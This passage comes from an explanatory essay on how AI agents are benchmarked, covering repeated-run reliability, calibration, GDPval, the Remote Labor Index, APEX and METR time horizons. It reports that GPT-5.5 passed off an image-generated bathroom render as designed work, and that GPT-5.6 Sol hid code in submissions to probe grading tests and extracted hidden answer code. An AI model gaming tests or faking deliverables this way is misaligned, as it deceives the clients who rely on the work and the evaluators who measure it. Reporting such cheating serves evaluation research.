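Some measured inconsistency comes from the grading. When Koc and colleagues had their AI judge grade the same 40 pieces of work repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Such reversals lower all-runs success even if the agent does the same thing each time, and the effect grows with the number of attempts.

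### Whether agents know when they are wrong

An agent that fails unpredictably could still be useful if it flagged the work it was unsure about. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be underconfident on GAIA, but nearly all the models remained severely overconfident on τ-bench.

Discrimination has improved less. The Princeton team measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5, and the agents score between 0.54 and 0.75. The lowest score belongs to the most accurate agent, which gets four in five tasks right but whose confidence barely helps identify the ones it gets wrong.

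Success on a long task is particularly hard to predict partway through. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through their work reported an average confidence of 77% but succeeded only 31% of the time. By the end, their confidence had fallen to 65%, still about twice the success rate. A warning at the halfway point would be more useful than one at the end, because a person could step in before the agent used the rest of the time or changed any records.

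Training may help, since little of it has targeted this problem. According to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), earlier calibration training dealt with confidence in single answers rather than the eventual success of a long task.

### Does unreliability slow deployment?

*New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan announcing the study, argues that agents' reliability lags behind their capability, and that this helps explain why they have had only gradual economic effects. In its view, mistakes matter less when someone reviews the work. Coding assistants could spread despite their mistakes because a programmer reads the suggestions, but nobody checks the work of an unattended customer-service agent.

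This is a plausible explanation, but the study measured agents, not companies' decisions to adopt them. The essay calls reliability one of several barriers. Its authors also think unpredictable failures would matter in high-stakes autonomous work until accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%. That threshold may be right for an industrial plant, but it is too strict as a general test of expert-competitive work, because many professionals would fail it. Repeated-task tests are also hard to run on people, who remember tasks they have already done.

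Rabanser and colleagues address the common argument that better models will close the gap. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but point out that current agents are far from perfect. The essay notes that a straight-line projection would bring full reliability in about three years, but rejects it because going from 99% to 99.9% will probably be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

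Newer models have become more consistent on some tasks, but there is no sign yet that they have on all of them. On the 507 business workflows, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all 20 attempts on 70 tasks and had mixed results on 215. Claude Opus 5 succeeded every time on 241 and had mixed results on 160. On the audits, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol both succeed 44% of the time on one attempt, but Astra succeeds in all eight attempts 13% of the time, against 18% for Sol.

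Better scaffolds also help. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) compared agents in scaffolds with models that wrote their code in a single pass, and most of the gains came from more consistent results on tasks the models could already solve. Even so, Claude Opus 5 in one scaffold solved 96.5% of tasks at least once in three attempts but 77.1% all three times. In *ShellBench*, the choice of scaffold made little difference on average but mattered for particular models. The share of tasks that GPT-6 Astra solved in all three attempts ranged from 37.7% in Claude Code to 54.7% in Codex.

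Retries can close much more of the gap if there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. With a perfect check, the agent that has a 75% chance of getting each letter right would produce a correct one within three attempts 98% of the time, while the agent with the fixed pattern would stay at 75%. Retries can therefore change which model is best. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of software engineering with five runs per task, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once and 9 every time, while GPT-6 Astra solved 36 at least once and 15 every time. A team with good automatic tests could do better with Claude Opus 5.5, while a team that needed its only attempt to be right would prefer GPT-6 Astra.

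Retries work well for code because a team can run each program in isolation and throw away the failures. They help less when an airline's AI agent pays a wrong refund on its first attempt, because it has already sent the money.

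## Comparisons with professionals on the same tasks

Repeated runs show how reliably an agent meets a standard, but only a comparison with people can show whether professionals would meet it more often. In some tests, experts compare an AI's deliverable with a professional's for the same task and decide which is better, or whether a client would accept the AI's. In others, experts write a rubric, and a person or an AI judge grades the AI's work against it. Rubric scores show how the AI compares with professionals only if professionals take the test too.

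### Experts choosing between two deliverables

The best-known test of paired deliverables is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. *GDPVAL*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, bases the tasks on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote in Excel from a price list, following World Health Organization standards that the model must find online. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) write that the average task takes a professional about seven hours. At least two experts compare the deliverables and choose a winner or declare a tie.

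At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

Because ties count in the AI's favour, a system exactly as good as the professionals would score more than 50%. With 14% ties, it would win 43% of comparisons and lose 43%, for a score of 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that, and the experts preferred its work more than twice as often as the professionals'.

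There are few newer comparisons with people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) doesn't include GDPval results. More recent scores come from GDPval-AA, a version run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, where Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with a chess-style Elo rating of 1,890. The ratings come from an AI judge that compares the models' deliverables with one another. They can't be converted into win rates against professionals because the comparisons include no human deliverables. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per GDPval task, against 60 for Claude Opus 5, though using fewer turns doesn't mean the work is better.

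Winning a comparison also doesn't mean a client would accept the work, since an expert can prefer one of two reports and still want to send both back. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about how the experts chose, including whether they judged as a paying customer would or relied on superficial features.

### Would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures acceptance directly. Most of its 240 projects are jobs that freelancers had completed through Upwork, an online marketplace. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) paid the freelancers an average of $41 for each old project, including the brief, input files and final deliverable. The work includes 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. A few very large jobs raise the averages to 29 hours and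 about $633.

Evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work passes. The team first tried a rubric for each project, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard uses a majority vote of three evaluators and reports 94.4% agreement between them. Nearly every early deliverable failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement figure is therefore weak evidence that evaluators agree on which deliverables deserve to pass, and this matters more as scores rise.

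When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record to about 4% by February 2026. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

Some reports give 16.1% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs now list 15.8%.

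The best score has since risen more than sixteenfold in just over a year, to 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, although that model still fails most projects. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) relays this result from Anthropic, which published it on 9 November 2026 along with scores of about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded freelance projects from the benchmark if they require physical labour or contact with the client, or if their results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded work that evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser, including back-end software. This leaves proportionally more work with visual or audio results, a weak area for many models. A score of 41.3% is therefore not an estimate of the share of all freelance work that AI could do.

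It is also unclear how much money these successes would save. By the simple delegation formula from earlier, using the AI on an average RLI project saves money only if running it and checking its work together cost less than about $100 at Fable 5's success rate, or $261 at Fable 5.2's. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, so its running costs alone could exceed its limit. These limits assume that the model succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects.

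### A floor plan and a faked render

One architecture project shows what the evaluators have to check. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, site photos and measurements, and asked for a clean floor plan with dimensions, options for arranging the furniture, and photorealistic pictures (renders) of a redesigned bathroom. An architect would normally make the renders from a 3D model of the room, so the client could expect the real bathroom to have the same shape as the one in the pictures.

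GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. Anyone who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work, even though the picture showed a room that GPT-5.5 had not designed. Fable 5 produced the most accurate floor plan and the most detailed 3D model of the three AI systems, but the Center for AI Safety judged that its work wasn't good enough to accept as finished either.

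The earlier agents often failed in more basic ways. Scale Labs found amateurish quality in 45.6% of failed projects and incomplete deliverables in 35.7%. It also found technical problems, such as corrupt or empty files, in 17.6%, and inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next, in 14.8%. A project could have more than one of these faults. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

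### An AI judge that was too generous

Human evaluation of this kind is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to see whether it could replace people. The judge opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team set the judge's passing threshold so that its average pass rate on four older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then applied the same judge to two new models.

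| Model | Automation rate, human evaluators | Automation rate, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge overstated the new models' rates by a factor of two to three, but it ranked the two in the right order and well above the older models. Across all the models, its ranking correlated at 0.90 with the human ranking. An AI judge like this can show that one model is better than another, but not how often a client would accept the work.

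The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that checking a deliverable takes the same skills as making it. To catch the faked render, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the shapes. A judge that can't use the program well will see only the attractive picture. This would also explain why the judge did well on older models, whose failures were often visible at a glance. As models get better at making work look finished, such a judge will probably find the remaining faults harder to catch.

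AI judges do much better when they only have to check short, definite statements. In APEX-Agents, the test of banking, consulting and law described earlier, Vidgen and colleagues found that their judge agreed with experts on 98.5% of 747 criteria. The judge wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that an output had met. With about four criteria per task, independent errors at that rate would fail about 7% of perfect outputs. But the judge made no mistakes when it marked the experts' own answers to all 480 tasks.

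OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval falls between these two cases. According to the Center for AI Safety, it agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agree with one another, and OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for them.

### Marking against a rubric

The tasks in APEX-Agents come from 33 simulated projects. For each project, a team of professionals spent five to ten days working on a fictional assignment, with one member playing the customer. They left behind an average of 166 files per project, and the agent has to find the relevant ones. In one task, the agent must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from a particular set of accounts. An output passes only if it meets every criterion.

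Claude Opus 4.6 led with 30% in February 2026. By autumn, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed a top score of 75.5% on version 1.1, by Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some of this rise could be because the test was revised. On APEX-Accounting, Mercor's similar test for accountants, the best score in autumn was 61.8%, by Claude Opus 5.5.

Agents' Last Exam, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, covers a wider range of work. In July, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported that the exam had 1,490 assignments, such as preparing a legal filing or designing a part for manufacture. An incomplete or incorrect deliverable gets no credit. The best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, completed 26.2% of the assignments. By September, OpenAI was reporting 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 55.5% for Claude Opus 5. The September figures may not be strictly comparable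 with the July score, because OpenAI published them itself and the set of tasks keeps growing.

Much lower figures for the same test refer only to its hardest tier. PYMNTS reports an average pass rate of 2.6% on that tier, and 8.6% for Codex with GPT-5.5. The October 2026 version of *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts the average below 1%. That average covers many combinations of models and scaffolds, including weak ones, so the best system can score much higher.

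DAYJOB: Tax, the test that includes Anna's condo sale, has 50 assignments. Surge AI reports a best score of 10.8%, by Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 9.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 9.2%. If every assignment had five attempts, as Anna's did, these scores correspond to 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, so their order means little. Models can differ much more clearly on individual assignments. GPT-6 Astra missed Anna's August 2027 deadline in all five attempts, while Opus caught it every time.

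Scores are similarly low on GDPx, which covers 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, law and quantitative trading. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12% in November 2026 and that nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks. They consider GDPval inadequate for current models because OpenAI designed it before agents were in common use.

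### Why the scores differ so much

Differences in marking partly explain why a model can compete with experienced professionals on GDPval while the best model fails nine in ten tax assignments. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each criterion in a rubric, independently of the others. If each task has four criteria and the agent must meet all of them, it passes 66% of tasks. If each task has 40 criteria and the agent must meet 95% of them, it can miss only two and passes 22% of tasks, even though its work is equally good. The real rubrics have a similar effect. When APEX-Agents came out, Gemini 3 Flash met an average of 39.5% of the criteria in each task but passed only 24.0% of the tasks.

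GDPval's standard is easier to meet than a strict rubric because it compares the AI's work with a professional's, which may also be flawed. An AI report that omits two useful points can still beat a human report that omits three, though both might fail a strict rubric.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. The professionals who wrote tasks for APEX-Agents could try them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and then make them harder. Kan and colleagues describe the challenge of writing tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time. A low score on such a test is partly a result of its design. It shows that experts can find work that the models fail at, but not how common that work is in an ordinary week. Choosing tasks this way can also exaggerate later progress, because a new model may do well on tasks that target the particular weaknesses of older models.

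The RLI avoids much of this problem by using jobs that clients had already paid for. Its low scores have more to do with the type of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, usually delivered as documents and spreadsheets, whereas many RLI projects require an agent to operate design software and notice when something looks wrong.

Finally, scores go out of date quickly. An article that put GDPval's 74% beside the RLI's 15.8% would compare a model from the winter with one from the summer. The table gives the date of each score and the business of the organisations behind the test.

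| Test | Who built it | What they sell | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | OpenAI | AI models | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI | Scale AI sells training data and model evaluation | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Mercor | Experts' labour and training data | 75.5% (autumn 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | UC Berkeley, Snorkel AI | Snorkel AI sells training data | 59.3% (September 2026) |
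| DAYJOB: Tax | Surge AI | Experts' labour and training data | 10.8% (October 2026) |
| GDPx | SemiAnalysis, 14 data partners | Research subscriptions, specialised data | 12% (November 2026) |

Almost every builder of these tests has a commercial interest in the results. Companies that sell models benefit from tests that make the models look useful, while companies that sell training data benefit from tests that models fail, because AI developers may then pay for data to fix the failures. Universities have less of a commercial interest, but Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026) describes the Berkeley test as a collaboration with the company.

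These interests probably affect the choice of tasks more than the grading. When OpenAI launched GDPval, the top model was Claude Opus 4.1, from its competitor Anthropic, which suggests that OpenAI didn't rig the grading in favour of its own products. The test with the highest score after GDPval's early results comes from a data company, so vendors don't always keep their tests hard.

### How professionals score

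A score of 10.8% is hard to interpret without knowing how a tax adviser would do on the same assignments. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes one of the few attempts to make this kind of comparison. Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, averaging about five and a half years' experience, to do simplified versions of four tasks from APEX-Accounting. Each task required them to search a company's files for the right figures, do the month-end calculations and deliver a table of results.

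The accountants scored about 37% on average, and the best of them did worse than Claude Opus 5, which scored 100% on all 20 attempts. Most human attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours, while the model took less than ten minutes each time. Mercor had intended to study how much AI helped the accountants, but they could not improve on the model's perfect score. At the median US accountant's wage, the accountants cost $10.35 per criterion met, against $0.21 for the model.

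The tasks were originally written to stump AI models, so the licensed accountants' low scores don't mean that they get most of their ordinary work wrong. The task writers included requirements that were easy to miss and that affected later figures, so one overlooked number could lose most of the points. They expected a junior accountant to score only about 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The participants also had no colleagues to ask and no experience of the company. Like the doctors who had to diagnose unusual cases without a search engine, they worked without much of what makes professionals dependable.

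Still, the study is good evidence that the model was better at these particular tasks. If accountants average 37% on simplified tasks, a lone accountant would probably score even lower on the full APEX-Accounting test, where Claude Opus 5 scores 54.5%. Barton points out that some benchmark tasks now take several experts tens of hours to build, and that one person could not complete them without similar time and help. The best score on GDPx, 12%, could therefore be better or worse than a specialist's.

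*FinProBench*, a financial-work test by Wang, Zhou and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud (2026), also provides evidence that professionals fall short of full marks. The researchers collected 1,723 real documents from China's financial industry and used AI models to extract the standards that people in each role usually follow. They then set 20 tasks, each based on a real document, and scored that document alongside the work of three agents.

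| Author of the deliverable | Average score out of 100 | 95% confidence interval | Tasks won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 73.7 | 68.5 to 78.9 | 8 |
| Codex | 70.3 | 64.4 to 76.2 | 3 |
| Qoder | 70.2 | 65.6 to 74.7 | 2 |
| Claude Code | 69.6 | 62.7 to 76.6 | 7 |

To make this comparison fair, Wang and colleagues based the rubric on separate documents from the same role, because a rubric based on the human document for the same task would have made that document the model answer. The professionals' published documents met only about three-quarters of the weighted criteria. The human documents did best on structure, accurate data, compliance and presentation, while Qoder did best on depth of analysis and disclosure of risks.

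The human lead of three to four points is too small to be meaningful with only 20 tasks, since all four intervals overlap. A bigger problem is that AI models did all the scoring. The four judges agreed on 89.5% of their decisions, but they could still miss the same errors, such as wrong figures in a report that looks complete. If they overrated new models' work as much as the RLI judge did, the real human lead would be larger.

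The RLI has a related problem, because its leaderboard has no score for a second freelancer. Suppose two equally skilled freelancers both did all 240 projects. If evaluators never rated their work as equally good, each would be judged better about half the time, for an automation rate of 50%. The more often evaluators rated the work as equal, the closer both freelancers would get to 100%. Human parity is therefore probably between 50% and 100%. Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3% is below this range, but much closer to it than to 100%. An average freelancer might also score lower than this reasoning implies, because the team chose the 240 projects from 550 and removed those that were incomplete or unsuitable.

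### What the tests leave out, and what they may underrate

Brand and Burnham mainly object that the tasks in GDPval, the RLI and APEX-Agents are too self-contained. The agent gets one fixed set of instructions and returns one set of deliverables. It can't ask the client what they meant, show them a draft or find out that they have changed their minds. GDPval and the RLI also supply only the files that the task requires, whereas an office worker has to pick them out from everything else. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would not show that AI could do these jobs from end to end. They expect professionals to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time delegating and checking them, as programmers already do.

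The objection is strongest for work inside a company, where an employee needs to know its policies and what happened last year. It is weaker for freelance work, since a freelancer often starts with a brief and a folder of files. The newer tests also address part of the objection. APEX-Agents includes irrelevant files, and DAYJOB leaves the agent to discover problems that the client hasn't mentioned. The low scores on DAYJOB could be explained by AI systems finding this kind of initiative hard, but also by the test's strict marking.

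Weak scaffolds may also make the tests underestimate what models can do. In the early RLI tests, agents had an hour for projects that took people 29 hours on average, and the software they needed was often not installed. Some agents used a Linux desktop, which doesn't run Adobe Photoshop, so they had to work with simpler programs. Brand and Burnham suspected a similar problem in APEX-Agents, where the agent had to manage 79 separate tools, many for things it could have done more easily by writing code.

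Safety filters can also lower scores. Kan and colleagues say that the overall GDPx scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are too low because filters sometimes interfered with tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. A blocked task is still a failure for the customer, but it is weak evidence about whether the model had the skill to do it. Filters can't explain the near-zero scores in finance and law, where Kan and colleagues do not report such interference.

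In its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents much better working conditions than before. Each project could run for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent acted as a demanding client, checking the deliverable against the brief and sending it back for revision. The team says this improved results because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. The agents still worked without human intervention.

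These changes make it hard to tell how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% comes from better models. An early upgrade to the software and time limit seems to have made little difference by itself, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75% with it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both had the full set of improvements, and Fable 5 scored almost twice as high. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, but its prices were also higher, and the team set both budgets so that most projects could finish. Most of the difference between their scores therefore probably comes from a difference in ability.

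## Measuring the length of task an AI system can finish

A score of 41% or 12% means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were. METR's time horizons, the source of the data for Ord's half-life, measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Agents are typically several times faster than that person on the tasks they complete.

### From stopwatch to curve

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks. Sixty-six of them, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Another 97 take between one minute and 30 hours. One of these, repairing the input files of a molecular simulation, takes nine minutes. The other seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

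METR first paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that no human attempted.

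Each agent then attempted every task about eight times (six in METR's current procedure), and a program scored the results. If a task produces a score rather than a clear success or failure, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds of success are (h/t)^β, so they are even when t equals h.

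Suppose an agent makes one attempt at each of 30 tasks, with these results:

| Length of task | Successes | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 of 10 | 9 |
| 1 hour | 6 of 10 | 1.5 |
| 4 hours | 2 of 10 | 0.25 |

The odds of success fall by a factor of six each time the length quadruples, so 4^β = 6 and β is about 1.29. At one hour the odds are 1.5, which gives a 50% horizon of 1.5^(1/1.29) hours, or about 82 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4, which the curve reaches at 28 minutes.

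Real results never fit a curve this neatly, so METR picks the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. If the agent had passed one more of the four-hour tasks, the best fit would have a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. That one result out of 30 would have raised the 50% horizon by more than a fifth. It would also have slightly lowered the 80% horizon, even though the agent had done better.

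### Two seconds to a working week

In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3. It doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Part of the improvement came from agents getting better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 of GPT-4's failed runs and found that in 12 of them the model had kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later model o1 did this in only two of 32 failed runs, although it gave up too early in 16.

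According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, which soon left few that were hard for the best models. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but *How to game the METR plot* gives a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1, with more tasks and new estimates for 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals. A month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, but it had not yet fixed the mistake that inflated recent models' estimates. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

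METR's update of 20 November 2026 extends the range of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. The new tasks include more open-ended ones and some estimated to take humans far longer than earlier tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra is among the models whose time horizons have reached about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

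At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with 3.4-fold under the 207-day doubling time. The 2025 paper extended its trend to predict a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, would reach 167 hours in about May 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months.

It would be unwise to rely much on that date. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four different trends to the version 1.1 data. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. According to the same analysis, METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

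### Why measurement is getting harder

The full title of the November update adds that the capabilities it tracks "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that timing people takes so long. Three attempts at each of a hundred 40-hour tasks would take 12,000 hours even if nobody failed, nearly five times as long as all the attempts in the original study. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The working-week figure therefore rests largely on judgement, which is weaker evidence than measured times.

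An agent's horizon also becomes uncertain when the agent passes nearly every task. METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it, and if the agent fails few of the longest tasks, the fitted curve could cross 50% almost anywhere. METR found that its results became more sensitive to analysis choices as models approached the limit of the old task suite.

Cheating is another problem. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its June release and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in its standard scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

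These runs produce the right output without the work the task was meant to require. The horizon therefore depends on how many cheats METR detects and how it counts them. In the 30-task example, changing one four-hour result from a success to a failure lowers the horizon from 100 minutes to 82. METR also thinks that how often a model cheats can depend on the wording of the scaffold's prompts as well as on the model.

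### Errors in the human times

METR's standard analysis treats each task's human time as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on 29 November, drops this assumption. It accounts for tasks with only a few human attempts, tasks with estimated times, and attempts that failed.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be as short as about 17 hours or as long as about 92.

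Multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, which depends only on the ratios between horizons. If METR's human times are all 2.3 times too long, then so are the horizons of GPT-4, o3 and GPT-6 Astra, but the growth from one to the next is unchanged. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend than in any single estimate, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together.

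Leaving out failed human attempts probably makes the horizons too short. In the original study, only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR averaged only the times of successful attempts. Someone who gave up on a task after six hours would presumably have needed longer to finish it, but that attempt has no effect on the task's estimated length. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

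ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, that could also change the doubling time. Suppose the measured horizon rises from one hour to 40 hours in 19 months, a doubling time of 3.6 months. If the people who did the one-hour tasks were typical professionals, but those who did the 40-hour tasks were twice as fast, a typical professional would need 80 hours for the longer tasks. The true rise would then be from one hour to 80, and the doubling time would be about three months.

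### Are longer tasks harder?

A time horizon is useful only if agents fail more often on longer tasks, as they do on METR's tasks. In the 2025 paper, the logarithm of the time humans take accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in average success rates. But Fithian, who analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, concludes that raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some early doublings therefore represent less progress than later ones.

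The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long they had taken professionals and found that pass rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models still cannot transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The centre therefore decided not to calculate time horizons for the index.

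When the centre made the comparison, GPT-5.5 had passed 15 projects and Claude Opus 4.8 had passed 20, too few to reveal a modest link between project length and success. Mixing kinds of work can also hide such a link. If long projects were more often in fields that suit AI, the success rate could fall with length within every field and still look flat overall.

A much larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), finds that success rates fall only gradually as tasks get longer. The researchers selected tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks, where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They prepared 12,078 examples covering 6,648 of these tasks. People with relevant work experience then gave more than 60,000 ratings to answers from 41 models, on a scale from 1 to 9, where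 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

Across all models, 60% of answers reached that level. Each tenfold increase in task length lowered the logarithm of the odds by 0.27. Mertens and colleagues calculated a slope four times as steep, 1.08, from METR's original data. The table applies both slopes to an AI system that succeeds on 60% of tasks of a given starting length.

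| Length of task | Slope in METR's data (1.08) | Slope in the workers' ratings (0.27) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting length | 60% | 60% |
| 10 times as long | 34% | 53% |
| 100 times as long | 15% | 47% |

(A constant hazard would be steeper still, with success falling from 60% to 0.6% when the task is ten times as long.)

The paper's title refers to what these slopes would mean for workers. If the curve is steep, a better model suddenly succeeds at a band of tasks that earlier models could not do, like a breaking wave. If the curve is shallow, a better model does a little better at everything, like a rising tide. Newer models in the study had improved by roughly the same amount on short and long tasks, which fits the rising tide pattern. Larger models differed from smaller ones mostly on short tasks.

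Three possible explanations do not fully account for the difference between the slopes. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks only reduces its slope to 0.99. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length could flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by an implausible factor of 5.5. Software is not the whole explanation either, since Mertens and colleagues found a slope of 0.29 for computer and mathematical occupations. In about half of the 22 job families, they could not distinguish the slope from zero.

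They think the nature of the tasks may matter more, which seems right. Errors can compound in METR's tasks, whereas the models in the workers' study got all the information they needed in the prompt and replied in at most 700 words, without opening files or using software. The computer and mathematical tasks would take a person about 20 hours on average, but a 700-word reply can include only the final product of that work. Raters may also have had more trouble spotting mistakes in answers to longer tasks, which would flatten the curve further. The study is therefore good evidence that task length matters less for written answers, but weak evidence about agents that must carry out the steps.

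### One improvement, two doubling times

Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of task at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's 3.6. But they warn against using this as their main measure of progress, because a doubling time depends on the slope as well as on how fast the models improve:

doubling time = slope × log10(2) ÷ monthly gain in the log-odds of success

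With a slope of 0.27, a doubling time of 2.7 months corresponds to a monthly gain of about 0.03. Over the 15 months from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, that gain raised success on 90-minute tasks from about 60% to 70%, and the length of task with a 60% success rate grew from 90 minutes to about 70 hours. Both figures measure the same improvement, but the second looks much larger. On a curve as steep as METR's, the same monthly gain would have produced a doubling time of nearly 11 months.

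On a shallow curve, the horizon also depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The 80% horizon in the workers' study never exceeded about five minutes. The study's preferred measure is the failure rate, which halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that pace continues, the study projects that by 2030 leading models will give acceptable answers to most of the tasks 88% to 97% of the time. It treats this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

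### What the hours leave out

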